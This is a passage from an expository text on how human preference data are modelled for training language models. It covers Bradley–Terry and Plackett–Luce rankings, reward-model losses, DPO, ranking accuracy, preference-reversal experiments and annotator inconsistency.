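With two options, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same probabilities arise if the person adds one independent Gumbel error to each reward and sorts the options by their totals. *Leading the field* (2014) notes that no other model that adds independent, identically distributed errors to rewards satisfies Luce's axioms. Thurstone's model, which uses normal errors, does almost as well for pairs but therefore violates the axioms for larger sets.

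### One ranking compared with three separate choices

If three summaries A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their weights under Plackett–Luce are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1. A person puts A first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665, and then B ahead of C with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731. The correct order, A, B, C, therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

An analyst could instead treat the ranking as three separate Bradley–Terry comparisons. A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731, and A beats C with probability 0.881. Multiplying these gives 0.471.

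| Result | Plackett–Luce | Three separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Circular | 0 | 0.127 |

The totals differ because a person who ranks all three summaries makes only one error in judging each. If they overrate B, they are more likely to put B above C but less likely to put A above B. "A beats B" and "B beats C" therefore occur together with probability 0.486, lower than the 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534 expected if they were independent. Once both have occurred, A must be above C in the ranking. In three separate comparisons, the person could still pick C over A, so the probability of getting all three in the order A, B, C is 0.534 × 0.881 = 0.471. Separate comparisons produce a cycle 12.7% of the time, which is impossible in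 a ranking.

The probabilities in the Plackett–Luce column also depend on whether the person picks the best summary first or the worst. Someone who used the same rule to pick the worst summary first, then the next worst, would give the order B, A, C a probability of 0.179 and A, C, B a probability of 0.216. This reverses which of the two orders is more likely in the table. A fitted Plackett–Luce model therefore assumes that annotators pick the best item first.

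### Training a reward model on rankings

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made the use of rankings standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for roughly 33,000 prompts. The training worked as follows:

1. The language model writes between four and nine responses to a prompt, and an annotator ranks them.
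2. Developers split the ranking into every pair it implies. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Each pair has a preferred response w and a rejected response l.
3. The reward model scores both responses, and the loss for the pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l).
4. Developers adjust the network to lower the average loss.

The loss is the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the annotator's choice. It is 0.693 if the two scores are equal, 0.127 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.127 if it scores 2 points lower. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected response. That probability is 0.12 when the preferred response is 2 points ahead and 0.88 when it is 2 points behind. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore have little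 further effect.

For summaries A, B and C, the three pairwise losses are 0.313, 0.313 and 0.127. They add up to 0.753, which is −log 0.471, where 0.471 is the product of the three pairs' probabilities. Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore treats them as independent comparisons, although the annotator made them together. If Plackett–Luce is correct, this does not bias the rewards, because Plackett–Luce implies Bradley–Terry for every pair. However, it exaggerates the amount of evidence. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, which is about the number of possible results of 18 or 19 yes-or-no questions, but splitting the ranking produces 36 comparisons.

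Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, since each response appeared in up to eight updates. They solved it by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. This also took less computation, because the network processed each response only once. Some developers instead use the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking as the loss. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the early Starling models as an example.

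### What comparisons leave undetermined

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward does not change the probabilities. Liu and colleagues conclude that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Developers must therefore choose the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

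For language models the ambiguity is larger, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. One could add 5 to the reward for every response to a question about tax law and subtract 3 for every response to a request for a poem, and the rewards would fit the comparisons equally well. Fang and colleagues explain that a global ranking requires a chain of comparisons between any two items. In preference datasets, no such chain links responses to different prompts. The reward model still gives a number for every response to every prompt, but how those numbers compare across prompts depends only on how the model generalises.

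This rarely matters when developers use the reward model to improve responses, since they only need to compare responses to the same prompt. It matters if they use the score to decide whether a response is good enough to show. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine and both answers are wrong. The annotator ranks the less dangerous one first, and the dataset records it as preferred, just as it would the better of two excellent answers. Ratings can record that both are bad, although they often disagree with rankings.

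The data also contain no direct information about options that annotators were not shown. If annotators saw only long responses, the reward model will still score a short one by extrapolating.

Comparisons also do not separate the size of a reward gap from the reliability of the people judging it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) handles this by assuming that the analyst already knows how much noise there is. The InstructGPT data show why this assumption matters. Two contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each contractor would have to pick the more popular response 84% of the time to produce that rate. But they would agree equally often if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest.

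The reward model predicted the choices of contractors like those it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy. If the first of these accounts is right, a perfect model could reach 84%, so the reward model had a lot left to learn. If the second is right, no model could exceed about 73%, so it had learned nearly everything it could. Collecting several judgments of each pair would show which account is right, but Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, observe that developers usually collect only one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the available datasets typically hold only the prompt, the responses and the label. An analyst cannot tell from these alone whether two annotators disagreed because of taste, fatigue or a misclick.

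### Careless lower ranks and best-worst choices

An annotator who ranks nine responses may choose the best one carefully and then sort the rest in a hurry. Suppose someone picks a favourite from A, B and C according to the logit rule but orders the other two at random. If the true reward gap between B and C is 1, B will finish above C in 58% of rankings instead of 73%. An analyst who assumes equal care throughout will estimate the gap at about 0.3, and more rankings from the same person will not correct the error.

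Splitting rankings into pairs makes the problem worse. Nine responses produce 36 pairs, and only 8 of them include the top response. The other 28 depend on how carefully the annotator sorted the rest. An analyst can keep only the top few places, which Fang and colleagues describe as a partial ranking, but this discards information. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate a separate beta for each place, which needs more data.

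In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, a person picks only the best and worst options from a set, which avoids the hardest part of ranking them. With four options, these picks determine the order within five of the six pairs. The remaining pair is the middle two, whose order the person is probably least sure of. With nine options, the picks determine the order within 15 of the 36 pairs.

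A common model makes the probability of naming i as best and j as worst proportional to exp(r_i − r_j). If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of naming A as best and C as worst is 0.540. Someone who makes three separate comparisons, and starts again whenever the result is circular, has the same probability of producing the order A, B, C. These rewards therefore give that order a probability of 0.471, 0.486 or 0.540 depending on the model, so an analyst who applies the wrong formula will estimate the wrong rewards.

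### Ties

People sometimes see no difference between two options. A dataset that records only a preferred and a rejected response can't record a tie, so developers must drop ties, break them arbitrarily or forbid them. If ties are forbidden, annotators who see no difference have to pick at random, which does little harm on average but makes them look less reliable.

Some statistical models keep the ties, including two that Fang and colleagues mention, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970). In Davidson's model, the probabilities are proportional to exp(r_i) for choosing i, exp(r_j) for choosing j, and ν × exp((r_i + r_j)/2) for a tie, where ν measures how readily people declare a tie. With ν = 1 and a reward gap of 1, the better option wins 50.6% of the time, the worse one wins 18.6%, and the rest are ties.

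The ratio of wins to losses is still 2.7 to 1, as in Bradley–Terry. So if Davidson's model is right, dropping the ties wastes data but gives the correct gap on average. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives the better option 66% of the wins, from which a Bradley–Terry analyst would infer a gap of 0.66 instead of 1, about a third too small.

### Near-duplicates and circular majorities

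The objection to Luce's axiom based on two almost identical buses also applies to rankings. Suppose a prompt has three equally good responses, two of which differ only by a comma. Under Plackett–Luce, all six orders are equally likely, so the distinct response ranks in the middle a third of the time. A real annotator would almost always put the near-duplicates next to each other, with the distinct response first or last.

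The problem remains when annotators compare only pairs. An annotator who prefers the distinct response to one duplicate will prefer it to the other too, so one opinion enters the dataset twice. This matters in practice for chatbots because a model's responses to the same prompt are often close variants of each other.

Bradley–Terry also cannot represent preferences that form a cycle, which can arise even when each person's ranking is consistent. Xiao and colleagues give the classic example. A third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds then prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair, missing the two-thirds majority in each. Nine responses have 36 pairwise probabilities, which Bradley–Terry has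 to describe with 8 independent numbers.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this is less harmful than it might be. They prove that if each comparison has a single label and one response beats every other, the reward model will still give that response the highest score. But the result does not guarantee that the gaps between scores are accurate, and developers also use those gaps when they train on the scores.

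### What developers collect now

Few developers today follow InstructGPT in asking for long rankings. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs. Annotators often also record how strong their preference is. Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, has used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint for its early Claude models, so annotators had to lean one way. Developers usually reduce each rating to a "preferred" and a "rejected" response before training.

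Reward models can also be trained on how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Meta did this for Llama 2 by adding a margin m to the loss, which became −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), where r_w and r_l are the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. If an annotator scored one response 5 and the other 2, the margin was 3, and the reward model had to score the preferred response 3 points higher to get the same loss as it would for equal scores without a margin. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

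Human judgments are expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract of around $500,000, under which developers discard much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. When a computer can check the answer, developers can make pairs without annotators by ranking a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one, or a response that follows a formatting instruction above one written without that instruction. These pairs look the same as human ones in a dataset, but they record correctness rather than what anyone wants. Many developers also use a language model to judge responses.

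The number of preference pairs used in training has grown, but their role has narrowed. Tülu 3, a fully documented open model from 2024, used about a million pairs. Much of the training after the first stage now relies on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 mainly on reasoning problems and added preference-based reward models in the last stage to refine its general behaviour.

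Some evidence suggests that developers gave up on larger groups too soon. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts trained a simulated one-legged robot to move by comparing its attempts first in pairs and then in groups, or the reverse. The group interface produced more preferences with a lower error rate, and in seven of ten sessions it led to a better robot in the same amount of time, though the experts found pairs easier to use. The study was small and used short movements, which people can take in at a glance, so the advantage may not carry over to long texts.

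### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that developers can train a chatbot on comparisons directly, without first training a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the original model. Developers call this original the reference model. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that it gives to response y, and let τ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. (Most papers write β for this number, but it is not the beta of the logit rule.) The best possible chatbot π* then satisfies

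π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on the prompt but not on the response. *FocalPO* (2025) shows the next step, which is to solve for the reward:

r(y) = τ log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log Z

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

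−log σ( τ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − τ log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) )

Developers adjust the chatbot π to lower this loss. Doing so still fits a reward model, in which the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one acts as the reward. The method works because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change how those responses compare.

DPO takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, but sources disagree on how much performance it loses. Lambert writes in his textbook that reinforcement learning still performs better for leading models, though he admits the advantage is hard to quantify. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, found that reinforcement learning with the team's own reward model brought no improvement over DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the relative change in two probabilities, so it can fall while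 the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The Bielik team corrected this weakness with a variant that penalises any drop in the preferred response's probability.

### Whether trained models order pairs correctly

Chatbots trained on comparisons favour preferred responses over rejected ones less reliably than one might expect. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested several open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It was below 60% on most of the common preference datasets.

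Some of the low figures have simple causes. For one dataset, UltraFeedback, the models had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which a random guess achieves only 4% of the time. Another cause is length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer texts have lower probabilities, but people often prefer the longer response. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four models scored 40% to 42% before an adjustment for length and 53% to 54% after it, which is still barely better than chance.

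Chen and colleagues also calculated what a perfectly trained model would score. If a share α of people prefer response w to response l, perfect training multiplies the reference model's ratio π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) by (α/(1 − α))^(1/τ). Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response, l, e²⁰ times the probability of w. This is quite ordinary, since over 200 words it requires only about 10% lower probability per word. If 73% of people prefer w and τ is 0.1, perfect training multiplies the ratio by about e¹⁰, or 22,000, which still leaves l about 22,000 times as probable as w. About 88% of people would have to prefer w for the two to become equally probable.

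DPO and RLHF are designed to move a model only a limited distance from where it started, so part of the low ranking accuracy results from their goal rather than from a failure to learn. Even with that limit, perfectly trained versions of the models would typically have scored between 73% and 99% on AlpacaFarm, 19 to 59 percentage points above the real models. These ideal figures are probably somewhat too high, because they treat pairs on which all the raters agreed as almost certain, but correcting this would hardly close a gap of that size.

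The remaining difference arises in training. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, which used Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time developers would normally stop training. The loss kept falling mainly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ordered correctly. In the example with the ratio of e²⁰, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the order changes, so a model can halve its loss on that pair and still order it wrongly.

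Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of a chatbot's quality, as Chen and colleagues say. A chatbot will almost certainly never produce either of two particular 200-word texts, so knowing which one it ranks higher tells us little about what users will see. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. In the Pythia experiments, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

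Later work has mostly explained or built on this result, and has not repeated the measurement on newer models. *FocalPO* concentrates training on pairs the model already orders correctly instead of trying to correct the others. *AMaPO* (2025) keeps ranking accuracy as its main guide to training, on the grounds that it predicts performance while the model stays near the reference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead examines whether the difference inside the DPO loss has the right sign, which is a fairer test of what DPO is designed to do.

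*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) qualifies the claim that the two methods share a goal. When the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one, the best RLHF model may still rank the rejected response higher, as in the example with 73% agreement. The DPO loss on a labelled pair always falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so DPO keeps increasing that relative probability beyond the point where RLHF would stop. With one label per pair, the data don't record that 27% of people disagreed.

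*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a starker example, in which the DPO loss improves while the chatbot gets worse. Suppose the reference model writes response a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. People slightly prefer a to b, and would find a third response, c, far worse than either. Since the reference model never writes c, no annotator sees it. Training could then produce a model that writes a 9% of the time, b 1% and c 90%. The ratio of a to b has risen from 1.5 to 9, so the loss has fallen, although people would now reject nearly every answer. To detect the problem, developers would have to ask people to compare responses from the newly trained model, because more samples from the reference model still wouldn't include c.

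## How the form of the question changes the answer

The methods described so far assume that a person has one reward function, and that different questions reveal more or less of it. If so, someone who picks a short summary over a long one should also rate it higher and be willing to pay more for it. Experiments since 1971 have shown that people's answers to these different kinds of questions are often inconsistent.

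### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles such as this one:

| Gamble | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | $4, with 99% probability | $1, with 1% probability | $3.95 |
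| Long shot | $16, with 33% probability | $2, with 67% probability | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the gamble they would rather play in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They had chosen the safe gamble 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they later priced the safe gamble higher only 6% of the time.

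Nobody played the gambles in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel. Under the rules, students did best by naming their true prices, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave a final one. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once in the expected direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safe gamble all three times but priced the long shot higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the safe gamble.

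Such answers can cost a person money. Someone who values the long shot at 550 points will buy it for 550, swap it for the safe gamble they like better, and sell that for 400. They end up with neither gamble and 150 fewer points. The experimenter interviewed 11 of the students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how they could lose points this way. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

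Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. A choice between two gambles offers no starting point of this kind. The wording of the price question also matters. When they asked students for the least they would accept to sell a gamble, the reversal rate after a safe choice was 83%. It was 51% when they asked other students for the most they would pay to play. Their follow-up study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

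### Whether random error explains the reversals

The logit choice rule allows for some contradictions, because people make mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether mistakes could fully explain the contradictions they found. They supposed that a share p of answers truly favoured the safe gamble, and that people misreported at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. To match the results of the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.29, but it can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits.

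Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, allowed for randomness more thoroughly. Their safe gamble was an 80% chance of £12 and their long shot a 25% chance of £50. Each of 184 people chose between the two gambles eight times. They also chose four times between each gamble and each of several sure amounts, which let the researchers estimate the sure amount at which a person would take the gamble half the time. The same people also stated the value of each gamble directly, by moving a slider, four times per gamble.

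| Source of the values | Average value of safe gamble | Average value of long shot | People whose values contradicted most of their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | £8.18 | £6.55 | 13 |
| Stated directly | £8.87 | £18.32 | 118 |

All but one of the 118 reversed in the usual direction. For 85 people, the typical stated value of the long shot was above £12, the most the safe gamble could pay, yet they chose the safe gamble all eight times. Random variation in choice is very unlikely to produce this pattern.

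People were quite consistent within each kind of task. Those who put a high value on one long shot tended to put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the value people stated for a long shot had a correlation of only 0.17 with the value inferred from their choices about the same gamble. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that valuing and choosing use different mental processes, and they decline to say which one shows the true preference.

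### One at a time or side by side

In these experiments, people priced the gambles separately but saw them together when choosing. This difference in display could therefore explain some of the effect attributed to money. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many studies in which people's preferences changed depending on whether they judged options together or separately.

Hsee (1998) compared how people judged two sets of dinnerware separately and together. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller one more favourably, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. The explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone, which Hsee had tested in four earlier experiments (*The evaluability hypothesis*, 1996). Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but anyone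 can see that a broken plate is bad. People who see both sets can easily tell that the larger one has more intact pieces.

*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* applied this idea to gambles by varying the display and the task independently. People who evaluated gambles separately favoured the riskier ones whether they were choosing or naming a price. This suggests that the display explains a good part of the classic reversal.

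A thumbs-up and an annotator's comparison differ in the same way, because the user rates one response and the annotator compares two. Suppose one response lists eight good restaurants, and another lists the same eight, two more good ones and one that has closed. The closed restaurant may annoy a user who sees only the longer list, but an annotator who sees both may prefer the longer one. Joint evaluation makes differences easier to notice, which helps if the differences matter. But users normally see one response at a time, so an annotator may reward an improvement that no user would notice.

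### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) looked for this kind of inconsistency in chatbot training data. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. Human annotators and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked, for each kind of annotator, whether the higher-rated response had also won the comparison.

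| Rating and comparison of the same pair | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report this as disagreement in about 60% of cases, but most of these disagreements involve a tie. Among pairs where both methods produced a winner, humans contradicted themselves in 34% and the model in 38%. Even these rates are high, since choosing at random would give 50%.

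However, the format of the question may not be the main cause, because annotators also disagreed when they all used the same format. The researchers compared one person's pairwise verdicts with the majority verdicts of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. This check is rough because it compares one person's answers with a majority, but it suggests that ratings differ from rankings about as much as two sets of rankings differ from each other.

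The evidence about why ratings and comparisons differ is also mixed. According to the abstract, human annotators rated denser responses higher but favoured accuracy in comparisons. In an example from the main text, however, raters penalised a response for its density, while the people comparing the pair preferred it because it was dense.

The format more clearly affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model.

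| How people judged the responses | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. Only the first row supports this, because a 0.7-point gap on 553 instructions is well within sampling error. Even so, a developer who asked for comparisons would have concluded that training on comparisons worked twice as well, while one who asked for ratings would have seen no difference. Ratings may simply be less sensitive, since they produced more ties. The models are several generations old, so the exact rates may not hold today.

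### Many small wins and one large loss

Ratings at least try to record how good a response is. A comparison shows only which of two is better, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this can lead developers to the wrong model. In their example, two models differ on three prompts:

| Prompt | Better model | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A, which avoids a dangerous error | 100 |
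| Second prompt | B, which has better style | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B, which has better style | 0.2 |

Model B wins two comparisons out of three, but model A is better overall by 99.6.

They turn this example into an impossibility theorem. If the data show only which response is better for each prompt, no algorithm can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of models and every possible preference, however many comparisons it has. The proof takes two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their data are therefore identical, so any algorithm must give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

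The theorem is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A labeller could also say whether they would rather fix the medical error or improve the style of two other answers. That comparison is ordinal too, and it would show which improvement they value more. Choices between gambles would also provide this information, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed, and Whitfill and Slocum mention them as a possible next step.

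Whitfill and Slocum object to the usual defence of RLHF, which is that Bradley–Terry infers how strongly people prefer one response from how often they choose it. They argue that almost everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and almost everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Because the shares are nearly equal, the model infers that the two preferences are about equally strong. This objection seems right to me only to the extent that the frequencies measure how easily people can tell two responses apart rather than how much they care about the difference.

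Training has to trade off performance on some prompts against performance on others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The data contained no information about which examples it was acceptable for the model to get worse on.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

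Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and it reportedly took them 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. If w is the amount stated for moving from response y to response y′, developers fit the reward function by minimising

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

summed over all pairs. A large w therefore pulls the two rewards further apart. A similar change to the DPO loss trains the chatbot directly.

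Whitfill and Slocum tested this in three ways. In the first, labellers judged two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. DPO using payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. This is the best evidence for the method because it compares the result with the labellers' overall judgment.

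The second test used simulated labels from an existing reward model, and the payment version earned 50% more reward. That was to be expected, since it trained on the exact reward gaps and ordinary DPO saw only their signs. The third test used the real labels and a real chatbot:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with stated payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
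| The same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, style differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, with gains on important pairs and losses on style. But both models are close to chance on the first measure, and the paper's "almost 55% more" wins on Arena-Hard amount to 2.1 percentage points.

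### People use scales differently

Researchers have long avoided numerical feedback because one person's 5 may mean the same as another person's 2. Money has a familiar unit, but $5 means less to a rich labeller than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's answers. If one labeller would pay $1 for better style and $10 for a medical correction, and another would pay $10 and $100, their answers are identical after the division. Labellers didn't have to pay these amounts, so they could exaggerate, but the division also removes any exaggeration that inflates all of one person's answers by the same factor.

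Dividing each labeller's answers by their standard deviation is right if the second labeller is richer or freer with numbers, but wrong if they care ten times as much, and we cannot tell from the data which is true. The division can also mislead when labellers see different material, because someone who happened to get many serious errors will have a large standard deviation, which shrinks all their answers. Counting every comparison equally does not avoid the problem, because it gives the same weight to someone who cares a great deal and someone who hardly cares.

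In the gambling experiments, asking for a price changed even the order of people's preferences, which raises a further doubt. Showing both responses together, as Whitfill and Slocum do, should reduce this risk. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* proposes that answers given in money can be more stable, because people compare an option with the market price of similar goods. Its example is the floor area of a flat. A better answer from a chatbot has no familiar market price, so labellers may get little of this benefit.

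### Answers with no preference behind them

So far we have assumed that people have preferences which the question may distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators sometimes have none. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They also draw on Slovic's later work on constructed preferences, which people form while answering. They sort annotators' answers into four kinds:

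| Kind of answer | What produces it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but must answer | The same reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
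| Measurement artefact | The task or the person's attention fails | A reply that merely repeats the prompt rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps a loosely held one | A reply about a political insurrection rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

To tell the four apart, they propose checking whether an annotator answers similarly when an item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order, and when different items concern the same value. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of these tests, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

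The examples in the table come from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These shares depend heavily on judgment, because the two kinds differ mainly in whether the content seems to give a person any reason for a preference. The cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

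A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often a person rates prompts with the same meaning differently. People in this dataset rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Among 281 cases where the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

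### What removing inconsistent annotators does

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, this filtering also moved average ratings by over 13 points, but in the results section that figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of annotators. In that case, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, if both halves rated equally many prompts.

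The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates almost everything above 90 has no room to contradict themselves by 15 points, unlike someone who uses the middle of the scale. The 18.6% is also hard to interpret alone, because removing annotators at random would flip some close votes too.

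It would be difficult to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, and annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

### Treating inconsistency as weak preference

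Economists can explain such inconsistency with a random-utility model, such as the logit rule. Under that rule, someone who picks response A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, with beta times the reward gap equal to log 3, or about 1.1. The degree of inconsistency therefore indicates how strong the preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they argue that it fails for non-attitudes and for answers that vary systematically with wording or order.

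Non-attitudes do limited harm if they produce purely random answers, because they shrink the measured gap between two responses without changing which one ranks higher. Suppose people with a real view pick A 80% of the time, and 30% of all answers are random. A then wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of comparisons, and the logit rule gives a gap of 0.90 instead of 1.39, about a third too small. This causes problems when random answers are more common on some topics than others. If people answer randomly more often about politics than about code, the reward model will underrate political differences relative to coding ones, and training will trade them off wrongly.

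Systematic effects are more serious, because more data will not average them out. If annotators tend to choose whichever response appears first, a developer can randomise the order and turn the bias into noise. No such fix exists for the difference between pricing options and choosing between them, since a question has to take some form. Loomes and Pogrebna's results show the limit of the economists' reply. A random-utility model described people's repeated choices well, but it could not also account for the values the same people stated.

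### Training people to fit the model

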